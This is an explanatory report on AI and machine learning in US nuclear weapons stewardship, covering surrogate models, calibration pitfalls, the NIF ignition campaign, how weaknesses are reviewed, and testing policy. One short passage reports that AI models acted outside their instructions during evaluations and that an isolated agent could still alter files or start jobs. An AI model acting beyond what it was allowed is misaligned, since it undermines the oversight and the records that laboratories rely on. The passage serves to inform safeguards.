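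The team 3D-printed the metal body as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. In May 2026 they dropped two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet (10 kilometres) above the Utah desert, and recovered one. NNSA (2026) called both tests successful. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and its instruments worked, but not that it would survive a real re-entry. Even without air resistance, an object dropped from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a long-range missile's warhead enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the vehicle is a concept demonstrator not meant for production.

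Official accounts make several claims about the savings:

| Claim | Source | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times cheaper | NNSA and Sandia National Laboratories | "Traditional" manufacturing or methods, with no costs given |
| Seven times faster | NNSA | "Traditional manufacturing", with no duration given |
| Five months to design, build and test | Sandia National Laboratories | About two years normally, so about five times faster |

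The two claims about speed do not match. If five months is seven times faster than usual, the usual time is nearly three years, not two. NNSA may have been comparing manufacturing alone, since Sandia's five months also include design. Those five months ran from October 2025 to March 2026, so they exclude the balloon drops in May. With the drops included, the work took about seven months, which is a little over three times faster than the normal two years if that figure also includes flight tests. The work began a month before the order that launched Genesis, so it is hard to say what the programme contributed.

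Neither account separates the saving due to AI from the saving due to the printer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional project takes 10 months to design, 12 to build and two to test. If printing cut the building time to one month, the project would take 13 months without AI. AI would then have to cut the design time from 10 months to two to bring the total to five. In this example, printing saves 11 months and AI saves eight. A fair test of the AI would compare two teams with the same printer and requirements, only one of which had the AI. Turner said that Sandia has data for comparing cost and time, but he gave no figures.

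He also said that one of the main difficulties was getting laboratories in different places to share design files. NNSA is trying to solve that problem separately. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud computing service with Amazon that can handle Secret/Restricted Data, which is secret information about nuclear weapons. The service is meant to connect the laboratories and factories and run NNSA's first Genesis projects.

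### Wrong answers on isolated computers

Williams describes the laboratories' classified computers as "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. This makes it much harder for an outsider to reach the model or read what scientists ask it, and OpenAI does not automatically receive their questions. An agent on such a machine cannot send secrets over the internet or interfere with outside systems. The protection is incomplete because people can still carry files in and out. Williams adds that the commercial model used for Aires Tide has safeguards configured for national security work, and that AI can support but never replace accountable human decision-makers.

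Isolating a model does not make its answers correct. A language model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and it may guess instead of declining to answer. Before adopting a model, a laboratory could measure its guessing rate, which is the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declines.

The harm from a given guessing rate depends on what share of the questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers ask 1,000 questions and the model can answer 700 correctly. At a guessing rate of 60 per cent, it gives wrong answers to 180 of the other 300 and declines the rest, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. At 5 per cent, it gives 15 wrong answers, or about one in 50. If the subject is obscure and the model can answer only 300 correctly, a guessing rate of 60 per cent produces 420 wrong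 answers, more than half of all those it gives.

Weapons work is obscure to a commercial language model, which should not have seen classified documents in training. Giving the model the relevant documents along with the question should make its answers much more accurate. The laboratories have not published error rates for o3 or any other language model on weapons questions.

A wrong answer from an assistant could distort an engineer's judgment of a weakness. In the earlier invented example, a rubber seal pressed with a force of 71 newtons and was losing 1.45 newtons a year, so it would reach its limit of 50 newtons in about 14 years. Suppose the engineer asked an assistant for that limit and it gave 50 from an old drawing, when a later drawing had raised it to 60. The seal would then reach its actual limit in about seven and a half years. The arithmetic would be correct and nothing in it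 would look odd, so the engineer would have to open the current drawing to find the mistake.

Agents make such errors harder to catch because they act on their own answers. An agent can detect when a program it wrote crashes, and try again. But a simulation may run normally with the wrong density for a material, and the agent may repeat the error in thousands more. Nobody can read thousands of input files, but a laboratory can use ordinary software to reject values outside an approved range. It can also have the agent redo old problems with known answers, and have someone independently set up a sample of the new problems.

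In 2026 AI developers, including Anthropic in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that models had acted outside their instructions during tests. An air gap limits such actions to the isolated network, but an agent there can still change any file or start any job that its permissions allow. Laboratories can reduce the risk by giving agents read-only access to a warhead's official records.

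All these checks depend on people who can recognise a wrong answer. Bahukutumbi, a fusion researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said of a language model being developed there, "You have to keep it honest". But scientists have traditionally learned to spot errors through the routine work that AI is now taking over. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox, "we need to be intentional about how we train the next generation". As designers from the testing era retire, their successors will have to judge the output of both the simulation codes and the agents that run them.

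## What can these tools not establish?

Simulation and machine learning can show what follows from a set of equations and measurements, but not that the equations are complete or that the measurements cover the conditions that matter. Laser fusion is the clearest public example. In 2010, scientists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility expected large energy yields based on the best simulations available, but by 2012 their experiments had produced less than a thousandth of the typical predicted yield.

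### Errors a surrogate inherits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulation code overstates the pressure in a part by 8 per cent. Analysts train a surrogate on 5,000 runs of the code and test it on another 1,000 that they held back, and it matches the code to within 1 per cent on all of them. The surrogate's pressure is 7 to 9 per cent too high, but the test cannot reveal this because the held-back runs contain the same error. Training on 100,000 more runs might make the surrogate match the code almost perfectly, but its pressure would still be about 8 per cent too high.

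A few measurements of real parts, accurate to 2 per cent, would reveal the error. Analysts could then train a correction on the difference between the code's predictions and the measurements. This works well wherever experiments are possible, but the correction shows only the size of the error in the conditions tested, not its cause.

Finding out why a simulation disagrees with an experiment can take years, as it has at the National Ignition Facility. Swadling, Farmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* that fusion peaks 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than the codes predict. Designers make the simulations match the experiments by cutting the simulated laser power by as much as 15 to 20 per cent. The facility measures its laser energy to within about 2 per cent, so measurement error in the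 laser can't explain most of the difference.

The Livermore team looked for the cause of the mismatch by starting with the empty gold cylinder that surrounds a fusion capsule, then adding windows, a capsule and a gas filling in turn. The mismatch hardly changed, which ruled out several explanations. Measurements then showed that hot gold near the cylinder wall gave off about 30 per cent less energy in one band of X-rays than the codes predicted. When the team adjusted the codes for this, the timing error in one experiment fell from 300 trillionths of a second to 100, within the uncertainty of the measurement. The adjustment is a fitted number, but physicists now know which part of the code to improve. A surrogate trained on the original code would have reproduced its error in the gold's X-ray output.

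### Conditions outside the training range

When a model has many inputs, analysts can easily leave its training range without noticing. Suppose the training runs for a hypothetical model with ten inputs cover 90 per cent of each input's possible range. Each input looks well covered when an analyst checks them one at a time. But a random combination of inputs falls within all ten covered ranges only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

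Researchers can extend a surrogate to new inputs by running the simulation code on them and retraining. Simulating a 60-year-old part takes no longer than simulating a new one. The surrogate will then reproduce what the code predicts for such a part, even if nobody has checked the code's predictions for parts that old. Researchers can't do the same for a model trained on measurements if no part that old exists.

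Many analysts combine the two by adding a learned correction to a physics code. The statistician Tony O'Hagan, who helped develop the standard version of this method, explains its weakness in the slides of a 2016 talk, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*. Far from the data, the usual correction shrinks towards zero, leaving only the code's prediction. An analyst who has seen the correction work well on young parts might not realise that it has almost vanished for old ones.

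Data is also scarcest near failure, where it would be most useful. The National Academies observed in a 2023 study that small changes often have disproportionate effects as a system approaches failure, and that data on failures is sparse and expensive to get.

Swadling and colleagues call their codes a powerful guide to "local" changes in an experiment but warn against relying on them for large changes in design. Livermore therefore develops its fusion targets in small steps and tests each one. Weapons designers similarly keep refurbished warheads close to designs that have worked, as far as ageing allows.

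### A good fit with the wrong inputs

A simulation can fit the data well even when its inputs are wrong, because the discrepancy term in the calibration equation can compensate for them.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, demonstrated the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulation assumes that work equals efficiency times effort, and the machine's true efficiency is 0.65. But the real machine also loses some work to friction, so that for an effort x:

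work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the simulation predicts 2.6 units of work and the machine does about 2.17. O'Hagan shows what happens when an analyst ignores friction and estimates the efficiency from noisy measurements at efforts between 2 and 6:

| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Stated uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Distance from the true 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.533 | 0.023 | 5 standard deviations |
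| 31 | 0.529 | 0.011 | 11 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.528 | 0.007 | 17 standard deviations |

More data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong answer. Adding a flexible discrepancy term captures the effect of friction and gives accurate predictions within the tested range. The estimate of efficiency becomes much less certain but still misses the true value of 0.65, and further measurements do not correct it. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) confirms that this problem is general. The analyst's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimated inputs however much data is collected.

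Machine learning makes it faster to fit a simulation to experimental data, but the fit is no stronger as evidence that the simulated physics is right. *Integrated Radiation-Magneto-Hydrodynamic Simulations of Magnetized Burning Plasmas. I. Magnetizing Ignition-Class Designs* (2026) describes an automated program that tunes fusion simulations to past experiments. It adjusts several settings, including three numbers that describe how materials mix, until the simulation matches measurements such as the energy yield. A match does not show that the materials mixed as those numbers describe.

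Knowing how the code goes wrong does help. O'Hagan added the facts that the machine loses nothing at zero effort and loses more as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that they could recover the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions like these.

Li and Xiong (2026) extend this approach in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. They divide the discrepancy into the error that would remain even with the true inputs, the error from using wrong inputs, and a small remainder. They prove that the data can identify the true inputs if, among other requirements, the analyst specifies the average size of the first kind of error over chosen sets of conditions. When they applied the method to mirrors used in making computer chips, it was significantly better than existing methods at predicting how the mirrors would behave at temperatures far above those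 in the training data.

This is progress on extrapolation, but it depends on the average error the analyst supplies. Li and Xiong suggest zero when nothing better is known. In the earlier car example, the simulation left out the reaction distance, which makes every stop longer. An analyst who assumed that this error averaged zero between 40 and 60 km/h would estimate k at about 0.01, while one who knew that it averaged 10 metres would get the true value of 0.006. For a warhead, the laboratories would need similar knowledge of how their codes err.

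Wrong inputs do little harm if analysts only want predictions close to past experiments, but they matter when analysts want to know an input's true value. If the best-fitting strength of plutonium changes with age, the metal may have changed, or the fitted value may have shifted to offset a change in something else. JASON's warning about statistical analyses of old test data applies especially here.

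### Testing the stated uncertainty

Predictions usually come with a range. If a method gives "90 per cent" ranges, about nine in ten of them should contain the true value. In statistics, coverage is the share that actually do. To measure it, analysts predict the results of experiments that they did not use to build or adjust the method, then run the experiments and count how many results fall inside the predicted ranges.

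Suppose they do this for 20 experiments. If the ranges are sound, about 18 should contain the result, and there is only about a 1 per cent chance that 14 or fewer will. A count of 14 would therefore be strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Five experiments would provide much less evidence, because ranges that cover only 70 per cent of results would still contain at least four of the five more than half the time.

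Good coverage can also mislead. A method can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful. Its coverage can also be right on average but wrong where it matters, as the radiograph network's was for the starting density of the porous metal. Coverage also depends on what the analysts compare the ranges with. If the surrogate whose code is 8 per cent too high gives ranges of plus or minus 2 per cent, its coverage will be perfect when measured against the code's answers, even though the ranges never contain the real pressure.

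When coverage is poor, analysts can widen the ranges until enough of them contain the measured values. This works well for parts that a laboratory can test by the hundred. For the nuclear explosion, the closest equivalent is calibrating a code on some of the old underground tests and predicting the others. But designers have known those results for decades and may have shaped the code to fit them. Good coverage on those tests also wouldn't guarantee good coverage for today's older warheads.

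### The ignition campaign of 2009 to 2012

A simulation cannot reveal a failure if its equations omit the cause, and a learned model cannot detect one that has left no trace in its data. The National Ignition Campaign, NNSA's first attempt to achieve fusion ignition at Livermore, was a public example of this problem.

The National Research Council warned in its *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) that the simulation codes of the time could not calculate all the physics together in three dimensions. Livermore's designers later added up the known sources of error, and Haan, Amendt and colleagues found "adequate margin for ignition with all of the designs" in *Update on specifications for NIF ignition targets*.

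Lindl, Atherton and colleagues explained in *Progress Towards Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, in late 2010, how they measured that margin. They calculated an ignition threshold factor, which equals 1 when the expected fusion energy matches the laser energy. A perfectly symmetrical implosion of their capsule would score about 4, and each imperfection would reduce the score. They simulated many implosions in two dimensions, varying the laser, target and experimental settings within their specifications. If the campaign met every specification, they expected about two-thirds of shots to yield more than 1 megajoule, with a median of about 8 megajoules. They added that the estimates would change as data arrived.

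The best shots yielded about 2.5 kilojoules, or about 1/3,200 of the predicted median, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012). The campaign completed 84 of its 86 main milestones, missing ignition and a smaller step towards it, in which the fuel begins to heat itself.

The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) praised the laser, the instruments and the quality of the targets, but found that the targets did not behave as the codes had predicted, which showed "a significant lack of fidelity" in the simulations. Designers had needed to adjust the simulated X-rays by up to 60 per cent to match the measurements, until better data on the capsule material reduced the adjustment to about 20 per cent. The predictions were so far from the measurements that the codes were of limited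 use even for choosing the next experiments. Several reviewers nevertheless hoped for ignition within a few years, but it took ten.

The forecast was so far off because its spread came from things the designers knew could vary and made no allowance for effects missing from the codes. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that even after the shots, when analysts knew exactly what had happened to the laser and the target, their detailed simulations overstated yields by factors of 3 to 10. This was true even of the best three-dimensional simulations.

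Later experiments identified the main causes. The X-rays were more uneven than expected, and in some shots more of the capsule's shell mixed into the hottest fuel. The "tent", a thin plastic membrane holding the capsule in place, disturbed the implosion more than expected. For one shot in March 2012, the best earlier two-dimensional simulation overstated the yield 15-fold. A three-dimensional simulation that included these effects overstated it by half.

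A surrogate trained on the 2010 simulations would have produced the same forecast in less time. The campaign's own account, *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, acknowledges that the scientists had to set specifications without fully understanding the physics of ignition or knowing every material property. They knew their understanding was incomplete but could not tell how much that would matter.

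The comparison with warheads is inexact because warhead codes can be checked against the old nuclear tests, whereas nobody had ever ignited a fusion capsule in a laboratory. It is closest for newly made parts and very old materials, where today's warheads differ most from the tested ones. However, Livermore could see its shortfall as soon as it ran the experiment. If a warhead code lacked an equally important effect, smaller experiments might never reveal it.

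### Could better AI replace physics simulation?

In 2023 the National Academies concluded that advances in AI "will likely complement rather than replace traditional physics-based simulations". They reasoned that weapons data is sparse and often indirect, predictions have to hold for decades, and the acceptable chance of failure is far lower than in most uses of AI. They also cited limits on computing power, reporting an estimate that a surrogate for the full three-dimensional evolution of an engineered system would take hundreds of exaflop-years to train with the methods of the time. One exaflop-year is a billion billion calculations a second for a year, so a computer twice that fast would need at least 50 years.

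Language models have since become very good at theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, able to search the web and to write and run programs, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 without web search, which would be unavailable on the weapons laboratories' isolated computers.

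Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases. The one problem that no model solved required working backwards, from a curve to the equation that produced it. An engineer who diagnoses a fault also works backwards, from measurements to a cause. But this was a single problem with tricky wording, so it is weak evidence that models generally struggle with such reasoning. Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. It tested whether five models could work out what would follow if a theory's conditions changed. Without outside tools, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the problems. Four did better with tools, but conceptual errors remained.

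This progress affects who or what might write the codes more than it affects the need for them. One TheoPhysEval problem requires a numerical simulation of air or water flowing over a flat plate. A system that can solve it could also help check a weapons code, derive a better model of a material or look for a missing term in an equation. The result would still be a physics simulation that the laboratories would have to validate. The National Academies' conclusion therefore holds, although "complement" may come to understate how much of the work AI does.

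Better reasoning could replace some measurements. Quantum mechanics determines how a material behaves, so a good enough calculation could in principle supply a property that nobody has measured. Such calculations remain hard for extreme conditions. Vorberger and colleagues note that theorists still have difficulty with how warm dense matter conducts heat and electricity, and with matter that is not in equilibrium. AI may help them make faster progress. But no calculation can reveal that a supplier changed a glue 40 years ago without telling anyone or that a technician fitted one seal badly, so somebody has to inspect the part or find a record of it.

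### Can AI find unknown unknowns?

Herbert Lin, a technology and security policy specialist at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI is "no better equipped than humans" to deal with unknown unknowns, problems nobody has thought of. People can sometimes guess at these problems, Lin writes, whereas AI depends on data and explicit frameworks. Machine learning can reorganise what people already know but cannot create new facts from nothing.

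The claim is too broad because it includes surprises that have already left evidence in the data. For example, software could find an unexpected crack by searching every inspection image.

Other surprises follow from known physics that nobody has worked through. The tent was one of these. Engineers had installed it, but the simulations left it out. An AI system asked to list everything missing from the simulations could probably have named the tent, as could a careful engineer. The hard part was telling which of the many omissions mattered, which took experiments and three-dimensional simulations.

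Lin's contrast between human speculation and AI is also less convincing than it was in 2025. Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Those answers followed from known mathematics, but no person had found them. The researchers also say that, in their experience, agents are still poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and tend to suggest new problems that focus on uninteresting details. Both failings would make it harder for agents to find an overlooked fault.

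Lin is right about causes that appear in neither theory nor records, such as an unknown reaction between two materials that have never before spent 50 years in contact. An AI system might suggest such a reaction, but it could also suggest thousands of others, and only a measurement would show which was real. Lin also points out that in every use of these tools, people can recognise a bad output only if they have something known to be true to check it against.

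One could compare experts with an AI system directly by giving both the ignition designs of 2009 and asking them to predict what would go wrong. Current models would have an unfair advantage because their training data probably includes the later papers. A fairer comparison would use the archive test proposed earlier for surveillance records, with experts and AI both looking for significant findings that the laboratories have never published.

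The questions that matter for the stockpile range from some that these tools can already answer to others that no calculation can settle:

| Question | What the tools can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What does the code predict for 100,000 combinations of inputs? | Answer it | A check of the surrogate's largest errors |
| Which inputs have the most effect on the predicted margin? | Answer it for the code | Validation, before anyone applies the answer to a real warhead |
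| How strong is a metal, judging from one experiment? | Narrow it | Knowledge of how the code goes wrong |
| When will a gradually ageing part reach its limit? | Narrow it | Measurements of similar parts at several ages |
| What caused an anomaly? | Narrow it to the causes someone or something has proposed | An experiment that gives different results for each cause |
| Is the stated uncertainty right for plutonium older than any yet measured? | Cannot settle it | Measurements of plutonium that old |
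| Does the code correctly predict the nuclear explosion of an aged warhead? | Cannot settle it | A nuclear test is the only direct check, though smaller experiments can reduce the doubt |
| Has everyone overlooked a way for the warhead to fail? | Cannot settle it | No method can rule this out, though varied inspections and experiments make it less likely |

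## What happens when a weakness is reported, and could it bring back nuclear testing?

Several groups review a reported weakness before anyone decides what to do, and most remedies do not involve a nuclear test. The laboratories can replace a part, the military can change how it stores or uses the weapon, or the government can retire it. A test needs the President's authorisation. The technical case for a test would be strongest if the doubt concerned the nuclear explosion itself, which engineers cannot fully check without one.

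### From an anomaly to a decision

The results of a significant finding investigation, including the cause of the fault and how much of the stockpile has it, go into a yearly technical report on that type of warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the steps that follow. Some dates and procedures have changed since then, but the main steps remain in current law.

In July 2026, GAO listed machine learning among the methods NNSA uses to assess warheads. No public account describes a machine-learning result going through the process, so the last column of this table shows where one could enter it.

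| Step | Who decides | Where machine learning could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Specialists who review the anomaly | Software flags an unusual image or measurement |
| Judge the cause and effect | The laboratories responsible for the warhead | A model ranks causes, or a surrogate estimates the lost margin |
| Challenge that judgment | Red teams and experts from a second laboratory | Reviewers test the model or build their own |
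| Assess the weapon type | The laboratory directors and, separately, the commander of Strategic Command | The result forms part of the evidence on margin and uncertainty |
| Choose a remedy | The Defense and Energy Departments, with money from Congress | A forecast of the part's remaining life affects the schedule |
| Order a nuclear test | The President | The result reaches the President through officials' advice |

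The two departments coordinate through the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of senior officials. The commander of Strategic Command also has a technical advisory group, made up mostly of retired laboratory, military and industry experts. The group reports how confident it is in each weapon, whether a test is warranted and where it disagrees with the laboratories.

Officials can interpret the same evidence differently. In the 2005 assessment, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate. The laboratory directors also disagreed with the commander about the long-term need for testing. GAO did not say which side saw the greater need.

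The full cycle took about 14 months, which is too slow for an emergency. Officials told GAO that if a problem required a nuclear test, they would notify the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, the President and Congress at once. This shortcut is sensible, but a president could see an alarming computer result before a second laboratory had checked it.

### Review by a second laboratory

Red teams can interview laboratory staff without warning management, and some of their members are retired, which makes them more independent. But in 2007 they had no separate budgets and could not run their own experiments.

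The U.S. Code allows but does not require NNSA to set up a stronger check, called a dual validation team. Its members come from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. They have access to all surveillance and underground test data, and must do their own calculations and pursue their own experiments.

A second opinion is less useful if both laboratories rely on the same model. Suppose, hypothetically, that each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious error. Both will miss it 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but about 5 per cent of the time if half of each laboratory's risk comes from a shared surrogate model. A reviewer who trains a new surrogate on the same simulation code removes only some of this risk, because the new surrogate inherits the code's errors.

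The law on assessments does not mention machine learning, but it requires each laboratory director to state whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate and to identify anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately. A director could use those statements to disclose that an important result depends on a model nobody has validated for parts as old as those being assessed.

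### Accept, repair, restrict, retire or test

Laboratory officials told GAO that they would rigorously consider four kinds of remedy before recommending a nuclear test: replacing components, refurbishing warheads, retiring some of them, and approving exceptions to the military's requirements.

The rubber seal in the earlier invented example would fall below its limit of 50 newtons in roughly seven to 14 years. If laboratory tests showed that 40 newtons was enough, officials could accept the seal as it was. Otherwise they could fit new seals, restrict the warheads to cooler storage or retire the worst batch. A nuclear test would add nothing, because engineers can test a seal on a bench.

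A fault in the pit is harder to resolve, and a single nuclear test would settle some doubts about it much better than others. One successful explosion would largely answer whether a change in the metal makes every warhead of one type fail, at least for warheads of that age. But if the concern is that one warhead in ten fails because of variations in manufacture, one success would be weak evidence against this, since a test would succeed 90 per cent of the time even if it were true. It would take 22 successes in a row to show with 90 per cent confidence that fewer than a tenth of the warheads were faulty.

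According to Betz in *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*, Vic Reis, the official who proposed stockpile stewardship, reasoned in the early 1990s that after about 1,000 explosions, a few more would reveal little about existing weapons. His argument is persuasive when the question is general confidence in the stockpile, but less so when there is a specific new doubt about old material, because none of those explosions involved a warhead as old as today's.

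A test would also take a long time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official goal as 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision. Under a 2022 directive, NNSA should be able to explode a stockpile weapon with "limited diagnostics" within 36 months. Such a test could show whether the weapon worked, but with fewer instruments it would be harder to find out why if it failed. A 2012 National Academies study found that complying with safety and environmental rules would take more of the preparation time than technical work. The President could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

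### False alarms and false reassurance

A wrong prediction can cost a great deal even if nobody proposes a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reports a weakness and experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is real. A repair programme would cost $600 million if it started now. Alternatively, the laboratories could spend $50 million on two years of experiments first, but a hurried repair would then cost $1 billion if the fault proved real. The expected cost of waiting is:

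$50 million + 0.2 × $1 billion = $250 million

On cost alone, it is better to investigate before acting unless the chance of a real fault is above 55 per cent. This comparison leaves out the danger of relying on faulty warheads during the investigation. That danger would justify acting sooner if the fault affected safety or a large share of the force.

False reassurance is harder to correct. Suppose a part will reach its limit in 12 years and replacing it across the stockpile takes 10. If a model predicts that the part will last 25 years, managers might start the replacement in year 15 and finish in year 25, leaving warheads with a substandard part for up to 13 years. If inspectors notice the decline in year five and the replacement starts at once, that period shrinks to three years.

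People usually inspect more parts after an alarm, and those inspections can show that it was false. If a result is reassuring, managers may inspect fewer parts, which is another reason to keep choosing some warheads for inspection at random.

### What subcritical experiments add

Subcritical experiments, which use plutonium and explosives but cause no nuclear explosion, can resolve some doubts about a pit. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 splits cause 90 more. Those 90 cause 81, those 81 cause about 73, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 splits. If every 100 splits caused more than 100, the reaction would grow. Subcritical experiments keep the plutonium below that threshold, so the United States considers them compatible with a ban on nuclear explosions.

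Subcritical experiments use plutonium rather than the substitute used in hydrotests. Scientists can compress new and old samples in the same way, compare how they behave and use the results to validate a simulation code. The code still has to calculate what would happen after a growing chain reaction began.

The United States carries out these experiments in a laboratory about 1,000 feet (300 metres) beneath the Nevada desert. It had done 34 by May 2024, or about one a year since 1992, and NNSA wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Because there are so few experiments, surrogate models could help scientists work out in advance which measurements would reduce the uncertainty most.

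Better instruments would help too. A 2016 JASON review, whose findings the Federation of American Scientists published, concluded that the margins of all stockpile weapons were adequate but that the Nevada laboratory lacked the X-ray equipment it needed. Scorpius is meant to fill that gap. A second instrument, Zeus, will send a pulse of neutrons into the plutonium. How quickly the resulting reactions fade shows how close the metal came to sustaining a chain reaction.

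GAO puts the cost of the three construction projects at about $3.3 billion:

| Project | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to the underground complex | $876 million | Fiscal year 2030 |
| Facilities for Zeus | $233 million | Fiscal year 2030 |
| Scorpius and its detectors | $2.2 billion | Fiscal year 2033 |

JASON preferred a start before fiscal year 2030, but on the current schedule Scorpius won't be ready until several years after that, only about two years before the 2035 deadline. An earlier GAO review found that weak risk management had already delayed one project and raised its cost, according to Seawaves' *GAO calls for nuclear weapon management improvement*.

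### Does better simulation make testing less likely?

President Clinton linked the annual assessment to testing when he created it in 1995. He said that if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him a test was critical to confidence in a weapon, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the planned test-ban treaty. GAO says the testing moratorium depends on a continuing assessment that the United States does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective.

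Better simulation supports the moratorium if it helps engineers find faults early and repair them with confidence. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, said in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. Ernest Moniz, a physicist and former Energy Secretary, has said that neither science nor military necessity justifies testing. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos when the United States still tested, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has carried out far more tests and has much better computational tools. If machine learning extracts more information from the old test data, the United States has even more to lose by letting its rivals collect new data.

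Hecker told Betz that his own designers had been "extremely skeptical" about replacing tests with simulation, and that he had to overrule them.

More simulation can also produce more doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each simulated scenario has a 1 per cent chance of showing a failure that is really an error in the code. A laboratory that runs 10 scenarios a year will see such a failure about once a decade. If AI agents let it run 1,000 a year, it will see about ten a year. Engineers can dismiss many of these with laboratory experiments, but they may be unable to rule out one that concerns the later stages of the nuclear explosion.

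By law, such a doubt can reach the President. The directors and the commander must list any tests they consider necessary. They must also list tests that "might have value" in resolving a problem, and explain that value. An unresolved prediction from a simulation could therefore lead them to list a test even if every official opposed conducting it. Because the reports are classified, the public could not tell whether the prediction was sound, but officials who favoured testing could use it to argue for a test within the government.

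The public record so far better supports the view that simulation reduces the need for tests. The best-known fault that simulation uncovered concerned a warhead's flight, and the military fixed it without a nuclear explosion. The opposing view may become stronger as new designs enter the stockpile. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new designs could lead to demands for explosive testing. A prediction that casts doubt on a design that has never been exploded would be harder to dismiss than one about a design with a record of successful tests.

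### Testing policy since October 2025

When President Trump began the current push for nuclear testing, he cited other countries' testing programmes, not a faulty warhead. On 29 October 2025, he wrote that he had told the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the military, tests warheads, and that it already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion.

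Later statements conflicted. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump, asked about underground detonations on CBS, said "we're going to test nuclear weapons like other countries do". Defense Daily's *Trump* reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News the planned tests were "systems tests" of a weapon's other parts, not nuclear explosions. In mid-December, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what, if anything, would change.

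Members of Congress asked about testing policy again at hearings in April and May 2026. Earlier administrations stated their commitment to the moratorium in a nuclear posture review, a public document on nuclear strategy. The Trump administration chose not to do a full review, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, and the Pentagon is reviewing strategy internally. As of late 2026, the United States has not resumed explosive testing.

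Some arguments for testing do not depend on evidence that an existing warhead is failing, so better simulation of the stockpile would not address them. In 2020 some advocates argued that a test would give the United States leverage in arms talks, and in 2024 a former Trump official called for tests of new weapons to maintain technical superiority. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, wanted tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand nuclear effects such as an electromagnetic pulse (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*).

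Congress has left the law on nuclear testing largely unchanged. In December 2025 it moved the conditional ban on underground tests to a new section, the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), and kept the clause that lifts the ban if another country tests. A Senate bill would block funding for any explosive test until the President reported changes in the stockpile's condition and Congress approved the test, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to reduce and eliminate threats posed by nuclear weapons*.

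The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatories, and a 179th state ratified it in 2026. It cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a specified list ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian government blames the United States for the deadlock, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

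President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested. The State Department has said since 2019 that Russia has conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy. In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny testing. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that international monitoring data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, and argues that a US test would lead to a chain of tests by other countries even if the accusation were true.

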